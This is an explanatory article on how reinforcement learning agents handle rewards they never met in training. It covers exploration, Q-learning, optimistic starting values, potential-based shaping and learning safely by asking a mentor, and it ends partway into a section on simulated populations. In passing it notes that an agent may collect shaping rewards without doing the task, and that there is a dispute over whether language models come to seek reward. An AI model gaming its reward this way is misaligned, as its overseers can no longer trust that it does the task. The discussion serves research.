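# Dormant rewards in reinforcement learning: can agents learn to adopt or avoid behaviours they have never experienced?

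## What a dormant reward is

In reinforcement learning, a dormant reward is a source of benefit or harm that was absent or had no effect while an agent learned its behaviour, but that may matter later. The name comes from Richard Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025), a simulation study in which a population of artificial animals learned to survive in a world without certain collectable items and then encountered them. A reinforcement learning agent learns from the consequences of its behaviour, and a new item has had none when it first appears, so it is not obvious what the agent could base a good response on or how quickly it could acquire one.

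### The parts of a reinforcement learner

A simulated forager lives in a valley where red berries and nuts grow. At each moment it is in a *state*, which consists of its position, its remaining energy and what is in view. It takes an *action*, such as walking, picking or eating, which leads to a new state. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happened, such as +0.3 for a mouthful of food or −1 for an injury. The forager's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

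Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. In the standard notation, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps away counts as 0.86 now. The forager cannot compute this sum in advance, so many methods have it learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total future reward that follows a state or an action. Reward and value can come apart. Each step up a bare hillside pays nothing, but the climb has a high value if there are nuts at the top.

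A forager that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out that it had underrated another. It therefore needs some *exploration*, which means sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best. The simplest method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 10 per cent and there are two actions, the one with the lower estimate gets 5 per cent of the choices, however low its estimate is. Another method, Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability that rises with its estimate. In Murphy's example, actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 get 45 and 55 per cent of the choices, but when the estimates are 1 and 9, the lower-rated action is almost never chosen. With this method, the starting estimate for an untried berry can determine whether the forager ever tastes it. A third method adds a bonus to the reward for actions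 the agent has rarely tried.

### A term in the reward function that adds nothing

Now let a blue berry start growing in the valley. Whether the forager can learn anything from it depends first on whether the reward function has a place for it. In Bailey's simulation the reward at each time step is

$$R = f\,\theta_{\text{consumption}} + b\,\theta_{\text{reproduction}} + p\,\theta_{\text{pain}} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \Delta C_j\,\theta_j$$

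Here $f$ is the mass of food eaten, $b$ the number of offspring, $p$ a measure of pain, and $\Delta C_j$ the change in the animal's holding of each of four "currencies", one of which is coins it can pick up off the ground. Each $\theta$ is a *reward coefficient*, the weight of that component in the total. In Bailey's main experiments, the coin coefficient starts at 0.3. For the dormant-reward experiment, he trained a fresh population in a world without coins and then set the coin coefficient to 0.001, a thousandth of the reward for an offspring.

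Strictly defined, a dormant reward is a component that is already in the reward function but contributes nothing, because the thing it would reward is absent and its coefficient is zero or close to it. Suppose the forager's reward function rewards sugar in general, and the blue berry is sweet. Then only the berry was missing, and ordinary learning takes over after the first rewarding mouthful. Suppose instead that the function has a separate term for blue berries with a coefficient of zero. That term will add nothing however many blue berries the forager eats, even if it thrives on them. Either something has to raise the coefficient, or the benefit has to show up through another term, as it would if a better-fed forager had more offspring and offspring were rewarded. Bailey's method for raising and lowering coefficients is RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), in which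 mothers pass adjusted coefficients on to their young.

Here, "beneficial" therefore means something different from "rewarded". A vitamin in Bailey's world is beneficial because it adds stored energy and makes reproduction more likely, and it would still be beneficial if the reward function gave it no weight.

The definition is also narrower than "never experienced" suggests. Someone has to foresee coins well enough to write a coin term into the function. Bailey contrasts this with a more ambitious design, in which the agent itself would recognise a new kind of event, perhaps because it was surprising enough, and add a term for it. He leaves open how to build that. His animals, which he calls Ents, could also pick up fallen fruit before any coin appeared, so the coin and the consequences of having one were new to them, but the movement of picking something up was not.

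### Four histories that look alike

Suppose the forager ignores blue berries after training. At least four training histories could have produced that behaviour, and they require different remedies.

The berry may have been absent, in which case the forager could not have found it by exploring and has no record of it.

The berry may instead have grown all over the valley and been worth nothing. The forager may have seen the bushes thousands of times and even eaten from them. It could have learned where they grow, which will be useful if the berry ever becomes valuable. Because picking takes time, it could also have learned to leave them alone, which will then be a handicap.

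A third possibility is that the berry was there and would have given a high reward, but it grew behind a thicket that the forager never crossed. This is an extreme form of sparse reward, which Murphy describes as reward that is zero for almost all states and actions. Better exploration during training would have solved the problem.

In the last and least intuitive history, the forager ate the berry and the berry had a reward, but the forager never observed it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a small example. An agent stands near the left end of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. There is also a button, and pushing it gives a negative reward. If the agent takes a coin without having pushed the button, the reward counts towards its total but the agent cannot observe it. A common way to encourage exploration is to start every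 value estimate too high and lower it as the agent observes smaller rewards. That method fails here because the agent takes the nearby small coin, observes no reward, keeps its high estimate, and returns to the same coin indefinitely. The best policy is to walk to the large coin and ignore the button, but the agent has to push the button at least once to learn this. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses the harder situation in which some rewards can never be observed, and defines the best policy there in a worst-case sense.

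Parisi and colleagues distinguish this problem from sparse reward, and the distinction matters in practice. If the reward is sparse, the forager can learn what the berry is worth by visiting the far side of the thicket more often, but if the reward stays hidden, more visits teach it nothing. A forager that ate a worthless berry may also behave identically to one that ate a valuable berry without receiving the reward. They can be distinguished only by checking the training record for whether the item appeared, whether the agent touched it, what coefficient it carried, and whether the reward signal arrived.

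Bailey's coins are absent and also have a coefficient of about zero. Other experiments often meet only one of these conditions. For instance, a rat that explores a maze before any food is in it learns the maze but not where the food will be, but its appetite for food was never zero.

### Before and after first contact

*First contact* is the first time the agent experiences the consequence of a reward source. Eating the blue berry counts as contact, but only seeing it does not. The word "respond" covers two separate abilities: acting correctly towards the berry before first contact, and learning correctly from the first berries eaten.

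Reward-driven learning by itself produces a correct response only after contact. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) explains why for the simplest kind of learner, which keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and action. If the problem can have any structure, experience with one combination gives the agent no information about another it has not tried. To respond correctly before contact, the agent therefore needs some link between the new thing and something it already knows. There are three obvious candidates for this link.

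- **Generalisation from similar things.** Red berries were good and the blue one is also small, round and on a bush, so a neural network that processes both with the same parameters may give them similar values. It will do the same for a poisonous berry that looks right.
- **An inherited liking or aversion.** The individual has never met the berry, but its ancestors' successes and deaths have shaped the reward coefficients or expectations it is born with.
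- **Knowledge by description.** Another forager, a label or a text conveys that blue berries are poisonous, and the forager can connect those words to the thing in front of it.

Curiosity does not belong on this list, because a bonus for trying new things brings the forager to the berry sooner whether the berry is food or poison.

In some test environments, an agent can respond correctly before contact only by luck. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, uses a grid world in which stepping on lava loses the agent a point and ends the episode, until the lava becomes safe without warning. The lava looks the same after the change, so the agent has to step on it to find out. Such experiments can measure only how fast an agent learns after contact.

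An experimenter has to measure the other ability before any rewarded trial takes place. *Phasor Agents* (2026) reports such a measurement. An agent explored a grid for 80 episodes with no reward apart from curiosity signals and a small penalty per step, and then a goal appeared. Before any rewarded trials, a version of the agent with a replay phase modelled on REM sleep scored 39.4 per cent, against 6.5 per cent for a version without any sleep phase. The difference is large, but it came from knowledge of the grid's layout. The agent cannot have learned during exploration that the goal was worth reaching, because the goal did not exist yet.

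An agent that improves quickly after a reward appears may be drawing on useful earlier knowledge, or it may simply be a quick learner. Meinert and colleagues therefore ask for a comparison with an otherwise matched agent that lacks the earlier experience.

Bailey's test measures learning after contact, because it ran for 20,000 simulated seconds and the Ents began by picking up a few items by chance. His description of it as a test of activities of which the Ents had no previous experience could suggest the first ability instead. All the Ents share one policy and contribute experience to it, so when one Ent picks up its first vitamin, the behaviour of Ents that have never touched one can also change.

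### What counts as a correct response

An agent responds correctly to new items if it adopts beneficial ones, ignores useless ones and avoids harmful ones. These are separate criteria, because an agent can easily meet one and fail another. For example, a forager that eats everything new gets vitamins but also eats poison. Eating nothing new would avoid the poison, but the forager would also miss the vitamins.

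Bailey's standard for success was that the Ents should discover vitamins and learn to collect them, and should not learn to pick up damaging amounts of poison. He then introduced only vitamins and plain coins, which have no use and take a little time and energy to collect. The experiment therefore tests whether the Ents learn to collect something useful and ignore something useless, but not whether they avoid an unfamiliar poison.

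Even if he had introduced poison, a population that left it on the ground would have been hard to interpret, because avoidance, unlike adoption, can happen by default. An agent with no habit of collecting an item and a coefficient near zero will mostly leave it alone, whether or not the item is poisonous and whether or not the agent has learned anything. A forager that seeks out blue berries, however, must have acquired a reason to.

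An untouched berry is weak evidence of avoidance, because an indifferent forager might not have bitten it either. Suppose, for illustration, that an indifferent forager bites a berry by chance at one in every hundred bushes it passes. Adoption would push that rate far above 1 per cent, and a few dozen bushes would be enough to notice. Avoidance could only lower the rate towards zero, so the forager would have to pass about 300 bushes without a bite before we could reject indifference at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

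A better test is to put the harmful berry on the shortest path to the nuts, so that the forager must take a detour to avoid it. An equally unfamiliar but useless berry makes a good control, because a forager that treats the two alike has learned nothing about harm. It also helps to check whether contacts become rarer after the first bad experience. None of this works for a berry that kills at the first bite, because an individual has no chance to learn from it. Only a response before contact, or learning by others that survive, is useful against such a berry.

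### Starting without a habit

Most research on agents in changing environments is about altering behaviour the agent has already learned, which is a different problem. Bailey's other experiments are of this type. His Ents start with a trained habit of collecting coins and a coefficient of 0.3, and then coins become dangerously plentiful, or turn into vitamins or poisons. A related case is *revaluation*, where the worth of an outcome the agent already knows changes, as when red berries spoil.

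An agent in that position has a habit of collecting and an estimate of what collecting is worth. Because it keeps collecting, it keeps getting evidence about what collecting now brings, which can correct the estimate. The forager facing its first blue berry has no habit that would lead it to eat the berry, no value estimate based on experience, and no data coming in, so it will bite only by chance.

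Missing out on a benefit also causes no visible failure. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a door in *NovGrid*, a test environment for sudden changes. When an unlocked door becomes locked, the agent's old policy will probably stop working, and the drop in reward gives it something to learn from. When a locked door becomes unlocked, the old policy still works, so an agent that does not explore may go on fetching a key it no longer needs. That agent still visits the door every time, whereas a forager may never go near the blue berries.

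With harmful things, agents that have no habit of collecting can have the advantage. Bailey describes his poison experiment as a race between the damage the Ents do to themselves and the speed at which they change, which is hard to win because they start out collecting readily. Ents that had never learned to collect anything similar would pick up little of a new poison at first and would have no habit to unlearn.

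## Theory: what a learner can infer about an untried action

A policy gives every available action a probability, so a forager that meets its first blue berry already has some tendency to eat it or leave it. That tendency depends on parameters that a designer set or the agent learned before the berry appeared. If the parameters are wrong, how long they stay wrong depends mostly on whether they cause the agent to try the berry.

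### What the update rules change

Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest methods, keeps a value estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent makes a single change:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

The bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that looks best in the next state. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards this sum. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) specify that the estimates for all other combinations of state and action stay the same. An untried action therefore keeps its starting value, however much the agent learns about everything else.

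Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning works uses an imaginary card game that shows where each estimate comes from. Each experience is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order, with the starting values on the bottom card. To value an action in a state, a player discards cards from the top until one matches that state and action, then flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability $\alpha$. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and continues from the state it led to, using only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching for a match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value and stops. Watkins and Dayan prove that the Q-learning estimate equals the most a player can expect to collect in this game. No card matches an untried action, so the player always reaches the bottom and collects its starting value. With a step size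 of 0.1, the search still reaches the bottom 48 per cent of the time after the action has been tried seven times, and it takes 22 tries to bring that below 10 per cent.

The theorem states that the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the step sizes for each state and action shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The sum can only be infinite if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this may look like a strong requirement, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when rewards and transitions are random.

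The theorem also assumes that each action's average reward never changes, which is false for a berry that becomes valuable late. After the change, the theorem applies again with the agent's estimates at that point as the starting values, but it gives no limit on how long the agent takes to correct them.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a preference $H(a)$ for each action and chooses $a$ with a probability $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{H(a)}$. After taking action $A$ and receiving reward $R$, it makes these changes:

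$$H(A) \leftarrow H(A) + \alpha\,(R-\bar R)\,(1-\pi(A))$$

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) - \alpha\,(R-\bar R)\,\pi(a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the rewards received before this one. This rule changes preferences for untried actions only in response to rewards from other actions. Suppose an agent starts out indifferent between two actions, uses a step size of 0.1 and gets a reward of 0.5 for its first choice. The probability of the other action falls from 50 to 48.75 per cent, although the agent has learned nothing about it. Once $\bar R$ reaches 0.5, more rewards of 0.5 have no effect. The formula does not include the untried action's own reward. Reward only scales the update that follows the action the agent just took, which also matters in the dispute over whether language models trained this way come to seek reward.

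Rarely chosen actions have nearly the same problem. On average, each update changes $H(a)$ by $\alpha$ times $\pi(a)$ times the difference between that action's mean reward and the policy's mean reward. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 1 and the other 0.5. If the agent chooses the better action half the time, the average change in that action's $H(a)$ is $0.125\alpha$. If the agent chooses it once in a thousand times, the change is about $0.0005\alpha$, or 250 times smaller. A trained policy that almost always chooses the same actions is therefore slow to shift toward a newly rewarding one, even after the agent has experienced the reward.

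All of this assumes that the learner stores a separate value estimate for each action. A neural network can also generalise from red berries and change its estimate for a blue one, but that change isn't based on any information about the blue berry itself.

### Two arms, one of which pays late

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. Arm A always pays 0.5, and the agent has learned this. Arm B pays 1, but only from some late point onwards. The step size is 0.1. Discounting doesn't matter, because no choice affects later ones. The agent picks at random on 10 per cent of steps, so the arm that looks worse gets 5 per cent of the pulls.

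If B's estimate starts at 0, it equals $1-0.9^n$ after $n$ rewarded pulls. The estimate is 0.47 after six pulls and 0.52 after seven, so B's estimate overtakes A's only after the seventh. At one pull of B in twenty steps, this takes about 140 steps. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the higher estimate, never finds out that B gives any reward.

Now let B's estimate start at 1. If B was absent during training, the agent pulls it as soon as it appears, receives a reward of 1 and stays with it. But if B was available throughout training and gave no reward, its estimate shrinks as $0.9^n$ and drops below 0.5 at the seventh pull, so the agent loses its optimism about B before B gives any reward. If B turns out to give a reward of −1, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.62 and 0.46, so the agent makes three harmful pulls before it goes back to A.

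| B's starting value | B during training | B's later payoff | Greedy agent | Agent with 10% random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absent | +1 | never pulls B | adopts B after about 140 steps |
| 1 | absent | +1 | adopts B at once | adopts B at once |
| 1 | present, paid 0 | +1 | gave up B in training and never returns | estimate has sunk towards 0, so about 140 steps again |
| 1 | absent | −1 | 3 harmful pulls, then stops | 3 or so, then one every 20 steps |
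| 0 | absent | −1 | never pulls B | one harmful pull every 20 steps |

The greedy agent in the third row estimates B at 0.478. A single rewarded pull would raise that estimate to 0.53, above A, but the agent never makes that pull.

The greedy agent ignores B in both the first row and the last. It always avoids the harmful arm, but only by default, and it misses the good arm for the same reason.

The figure of 140 steps depends heavily on the settings. With 1 per cent random choices, it rises to about 1,400. How the agent averages rewards matters even more. Suppose it takes the plain average of all rewards from B instead of using a constant step size. If B was previously absent, the first rewarded pull sets the average to 1, and the agent adopts B after about 20 steps. If the agent had already pulled B 100 times without reward, it would need 101 rewarded pulls to bring the average above 0.5,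 which would take about 2,000 steps, a hundred times as long as if B had been absent.

Both arms are also available at every step, which makes random exploration look more effective than it is. If the blue berry is three steps off the usual path and the agent has a 5 per cent chance of taking each of those steps, an attempt has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the berry.

### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

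A starting value is optimistic if it is higher than what the action really brings, and pessimistic if it is lower. If rewards are never negative, a starting value of zero is pessimistic because it is the lowest possible value. The exploration method in *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) adds a reward that is never positive, so estimates that start at zero are optimistic and encourage exploration. To find out how much of the benefit came from the starting values, the researchers also gave the comparison agents optimistic ones, starting every action at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving 1 at every step forever. Those agents improved, but the new method still explored more efficiently. In a world with both food and injuries, such as Bailey's, a starting value of zero would be pessimistic about the food and optimistic about the injuries.

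Optimism about one untried action also affects what the agent does in other states. The maximum in the Q-learning update passes the high estimate back to the states that lead to it, so the agent tends to return to places where it has left something untried. This can help it find distant rewards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) cites results for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal. The time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

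Wiewiora's own result concerns another way of giving an agent advance knowledge. A designer who suspects that blue berries are good could pay a small extra reward for progress towards them. Extra rewards are risky, because an agent may find a way to collect them without doing the task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, like a height on a map, and the agent receives

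$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Walking in a circle then yields no net gain, and a policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it.

Wiewiora proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward is equivalent to choosing different starting values. The proof compares two Q-learners that have identical experiences. One starts from $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward, while the other starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and does not. In the second learner's update, the estimate for the next state includes an additional $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the current estimate includes an additional $\Phi(s)$. The difference, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, equals the shaping reward that the first learner receives. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at every step, and the gap between them remains $\Phi(s)$. Because that gap is the same for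 all actions in a state, any policy that depends only on differences between the estimates for those actions behaves identically in both learners. Such policies include greedy, $\varepsilon$-greedy and Boltzmann action selection.

The equivalence means that a potential cannot favour an untried action over others in the same state, because it raises all their estimates equally. It cannot favour the blue berry over the red one when both are within reach. The two-arm example has only one state, so a potential has no effect there. A designer who wants B to start at 1 has to set B's estimate directly.

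The equivalence also distinguishes a high starting value from a high reward coefficient, either of which could be described as "the agent was born liking berries". The starting value's influence fades with experience, by a factor of 0.9 per try in the example, but the coefficient's influence persists because the agent receives the reward for every berry it eats, useful or not. Bailey's RULE changes coefficients, and its inherited expectations are benchmarks for accumulated reward, not starting values of the kind discussed here.

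*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the result's conditions unrealistically strict, because the two learners must receive the same sequence of samples. It also reports earlier findings that, for agents that act at random a fixed fraction of the time, learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the best potential available, the true optimal value of each state. The right action in each state then has a value of zero, and all others have negative values. If the agent's estimates start at zero, finding a right action early doesn't help, because it looks no better than the untried ones. If the estimates start slightly too low, the estimate for the first right action rises above the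 rest and the agent can stop searching. A little pessimism is therefore faster when the agent has accurate advance knowledge, although optimism is useful when it knows nothing about its options.

### Why neural networks lose their optimism

When estimates are stored in a table, an optimistic estimate stays high until the agent tries the action. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) shows that it may not stay high in a neural network. The designer can make the network's first outputs high by raising a constant in the last layer, but training on the actions the agent does take changes the shared parameters, and with them the estimates for everything else. In one example, ten networks all start with that constant at 3. After training on a few data points, their estimates for inputs away from those points vary widely, and many are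 no longer high.

Common ways of initialising a network produce values near zero, which is pessimistic when rewards are never negative. Rashid and colleagues describe an agent that starts with estimates of zero and always chooses greedily between two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1. Its first choice is random, but that action's estimate then rises above zero, so the agent repeats it forever. The agent is equally likely to settle on either action.

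The usual novelty bonus makes this worse. The agent receives it only for actions it takes, so the first action it happens to take looks even better, and the one it has never taken gains nothing unless the network generalises to it.

Their solution is to keep the optimism outside the network. The agent compares actions by

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often it has tried the action, and $C$ and $M$ are positive constants. An untried action gets the full bonus $C$ whatever the network computes. The agent also uses $Q^+$ in place of $Q$ when it estimates the value of the next state, so the optimism spreads backwards as it does in a table. For the tabular version, Rashid and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward lost while learning, and show that without the bonus at the moment of choice the agent can do badly even in simple problems. In hard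 exploration tasks, the neural-network version beat agents that only received novelty rewards.

The effect on a new reward source depends on how fast the bonus decays. In the two-arm example, B's estimate starts at 0, $C=1$, and A has already been pulled 100 times. If $M=1$, B's score is 1 before its first pull and stays between 0.52 and 0.61 through the next six, always just ahead of A, until B's estimate is high enough to keep it ahead without the bonus. If $M=2$, B's score drops to 0.35 after one rewarded pull, and the agent goes back to A even though B is better. If $M=1$ and B instead gives a reward of $-1$, the agent stops pulling B after one harmful pull, compared with three in the table above.

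The method requires a count, and there is no obvious way to count when the agent's observations are images. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Rashid and colleagues counted over a reduced version of the screen. Such a reduction could erase a small new object, and the agent would then treat a scene with a blue berry as one it had seen many times. A count also has the same weakness as a high starting value when the item was previously present but worthless. After 50 unrewarded pulls, the bonus for B has shrunk to about 0.02, and it does not rise again when B starts to give rewards.

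### A bonus that grows with neglect

For an item that was there all along, the agent needs a reason to go back and check. Dyna-Q+ provides one. It belongs to a family of methods called Dyna, in which the agent learns a model of its world from experience and uses it to plan: between real steps, it replays remembered transitions and updates its estimates as though they had just happened. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to these imagined transitions. If the agent last tried an action $\tau$ steps ago and the model predicts a reward of $r$, planning uses

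$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. The longer the agent has neglected an action, the more attractive it becomes.

A textbook maze shows the effect. A barrier separates the start from the goal, and at first the only route goes around its left end. After 3,000 steps a gap opens at the right end, giving a shorter route while leaving the old one open. Plain Dyna-Q, which had no bonus but did make some random moves, never took the shortcut. Its model still had a wall where the gap was, so planning kept selecting the route on the left. It could have found the gap only through a long run of random moves that happened to lead there. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut because its bonus adds up along sequences of neglected moves, and planning can put such a sequence together.

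In a companion maze the change is for the worse, because the short route closes and a longer one opens elsewhere. The old plan fails every time the agents try it, so both find the new route after wandering for a while without reward. The NovGrid door shows the same contrast.

In the two-arm example, an agent that adds $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ to each estimate when it chooses, with $\kappa=0.05$, would try a B valued at 0 about every 100 steps. This works equally well whether B was absent or present but worthless, because the bonus depends only on the time since B was last tried. However, the agent never stops checking. Even if it has thoroughly learned that B gives a reward of $-1$, it still tries B about every 900 steps.

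The square root is a rule of thumb for how likely the world is to have changed. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski replaced it with a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and compared the result with Sutton's Dyna system in mazes whose barriers move. An agent that knows how often barriers move can roughly decide when it is worth going back to check, but it has no such record to learn from when a kind of berry appears for the first time.

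### Errors that experience does not correct

The two mazes and the two arms all show the same imbalance. An agent that overrates an action takes it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underrates one avoids it, so the estimate stays wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and from then on avoided cold ones too. They explored the learning process itself as an explanation for why people and organisations often look averse to risk and change, which is more commonly attributed to a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty.

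Bad luck alone can make an agent abandon the better arm. Suppose arm B gives a reward of 3 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 1, while arm A always gives 0.5. A greedy agent starts with an estimate of 0.6 for B, which is too low but high enough that the agent tries B. If the first pull gives −1, the estimate falls to 0.44 and the agent never chooses B again. Half of all such agents therefore abandon B after one pull, and others will do so later after a run of bad luck. The population would appear to prefer the safe option, even though no agent's reward function includes a term for risk.

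Some random exploration reduces the effect but does not remove it. In a later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose an option less often when it looks bad, rather than dropping it. They correct their low estimates less often than their high ones, so their beliefs are still too negative on average.

This predicts that dormant rewards will lead to more missed benefits than persistent harmful habits, as long as the harm is small enough to learn from. It also means that a single bad experience with a new item can do more lasting damage than no experience, particularly if the item is usually good.

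### Harm that cannot be undone

The imbalance reverses when the mistake is fatal. An agent that wrongly avoids a good berry may still discover it later, but it cannot recover from eating a deadly one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with performance guarantees try essentially everything, which makes sense only if the agent can recover from every mistake.

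A problem with two actions shows why cleverer trial and error will not help. One action leads to a state with high reward forever (Heaven), the other to a state with low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates in advance which is which. An agent that tries one to find out can never leave the state it reaches. An agent that tries neither, if the problem allows that, learns nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to group earlier theory by how it avoids the difficulty. Much of that theory assumes that the agent restarts periodically, or that it can get from any state to any other. Some work judges the agent only by how well it does from whatever state it has reached. By that standard any behaviour in Hell is optimal, since all actions there are equally bad. A smaller group of papers gives the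 agent knowledge in advance, such as a policy known to be safe.

Plaut and his co-authors instead let the agent query a *mentor* at each step, who shows what they would do in the current situation. In the 2024 model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its score is their product, which is its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe, and its *regret* is the mentor's score minus its own.

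This sets a much higher standard than usual. In ordinary theory, the average loss per step only has to go to zero as the run gets longer. An agent could meet that standard while making 1,000 mistakes in a million steps and 10,000 in a hundred million. If any of those mistakes can be fatal, the total risk has to go to zero, and the agent must also ask less and less often.

An agent that can ask a mentor for help still has to decide when to ask. To make this possible, the papers assume *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, any agent that asks at a vanishing rate is in general almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, though the mentor would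 certainly avoid it.

The construction relies on many small risks. Situations are points on a line divided into short sections, and each section has its own safe action, which reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, there are 10,000 sections, and risk grows at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. The agent never asks about at least nine in ten sections, and there it can only guess. No wrong guess carries a risk above 1 in 20,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

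The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that an ordinary learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the class can produce. The algorithm then combines two parts. One learns to predict the mentor from occasional random questions, which keeps the number of mistakes low. The other compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action that the agent is about to take. If none is close enough, the agent asks the mentor. Any remaining mistake therefore happens near a situation in which the mentor approved the same action, and local generalisation limits the harm it does. Because mistakes are few and each does little harm, the total risk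 goes to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the rate of asking.

A forager that eats only what its mentor eats might survive but still do poorly in other respects. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that the same algorithm also obtains nearly as much reward as the mentor, in worlds with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states. The agent never sees which outcomes count as catastrophic, so it has to behave safely under every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions. To do this, it must visit nearly the same states as the mentor with nearly the same frequencies, so it collects nearly the same reward.

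The rates are weak, however. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, both the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Leaving constants aside, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions when $n=1$ and over 530,000 when $n=10$. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but in any realistic world it would ask about most things for a very long time. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs an exact measure of how similar two situations are, and building a reliable detector of unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

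For dormant rewards, the guarantee has two further gaps. First, it compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent whose mentor walks past blue berries will do the same, however nourishing they are. An earlier result by Kosoy (2019), as Plaut and colleagues describe it, lets the agent outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but it assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world. Second, the guarantee doesn't cover familiar things that become dangerous, because the agent asks the mentor when a situation looks new, and the mentor's policy is fixed from the start. The agent will ask about a blue berry that nobody has seen before if its encoding separates blue berries from red ones, but it won't ask about a red berry that has turned poisonous without changing its appearance.

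Often the agent has no mentor to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, and assumes that the agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere. Its algorithm experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake will not be catastrophic, which in effect means close to what the agent already knows. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step goes to zero, at a rate that depends on how often the agent meets very unfamiliar situations. If every situation is far from the agent's experience, the paper proves that there is no safe way to explore and no such guarantee is possible.

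A berry can be too harmful to sample freely without being deadly at the first bite. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who survives a serious case of food poisoning and is more careful with food afterwards. Their model excludes this kind of learning, because its agent never observes any rewards or harms and learns only from the mentor's answers.

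## Simulated populations: changing behaviour already learned

A habit that turns harmful should be easier to correct than a missed benefit, because an agent that acts on the habit keeps getting evidence about it. In Bailey's first three experiments, that evidence was often not enough. The Ents kept picking up coins as the supply became dangerous, and further learning only delayed their extinction. Most populations survived if their reward function could also change, unless conditions worsened too fast.

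### The world of the Ents

The Ents live on a flat surface where plants grow from light. Fifty times a second, each Ent can turn, push itself forwards or backwards, bite, pick something up or drop it, among other actions. All of this uses energy, which the Ent replaces by eating plants, other Ents, or cakes that it makes from inedible fruit. An Ent without stored energy burns its own body mass and dies when too little is left. At the start of the experiments, the longest possible life is 200 seconds, and a newborn has enough energy for about 10 seconds.

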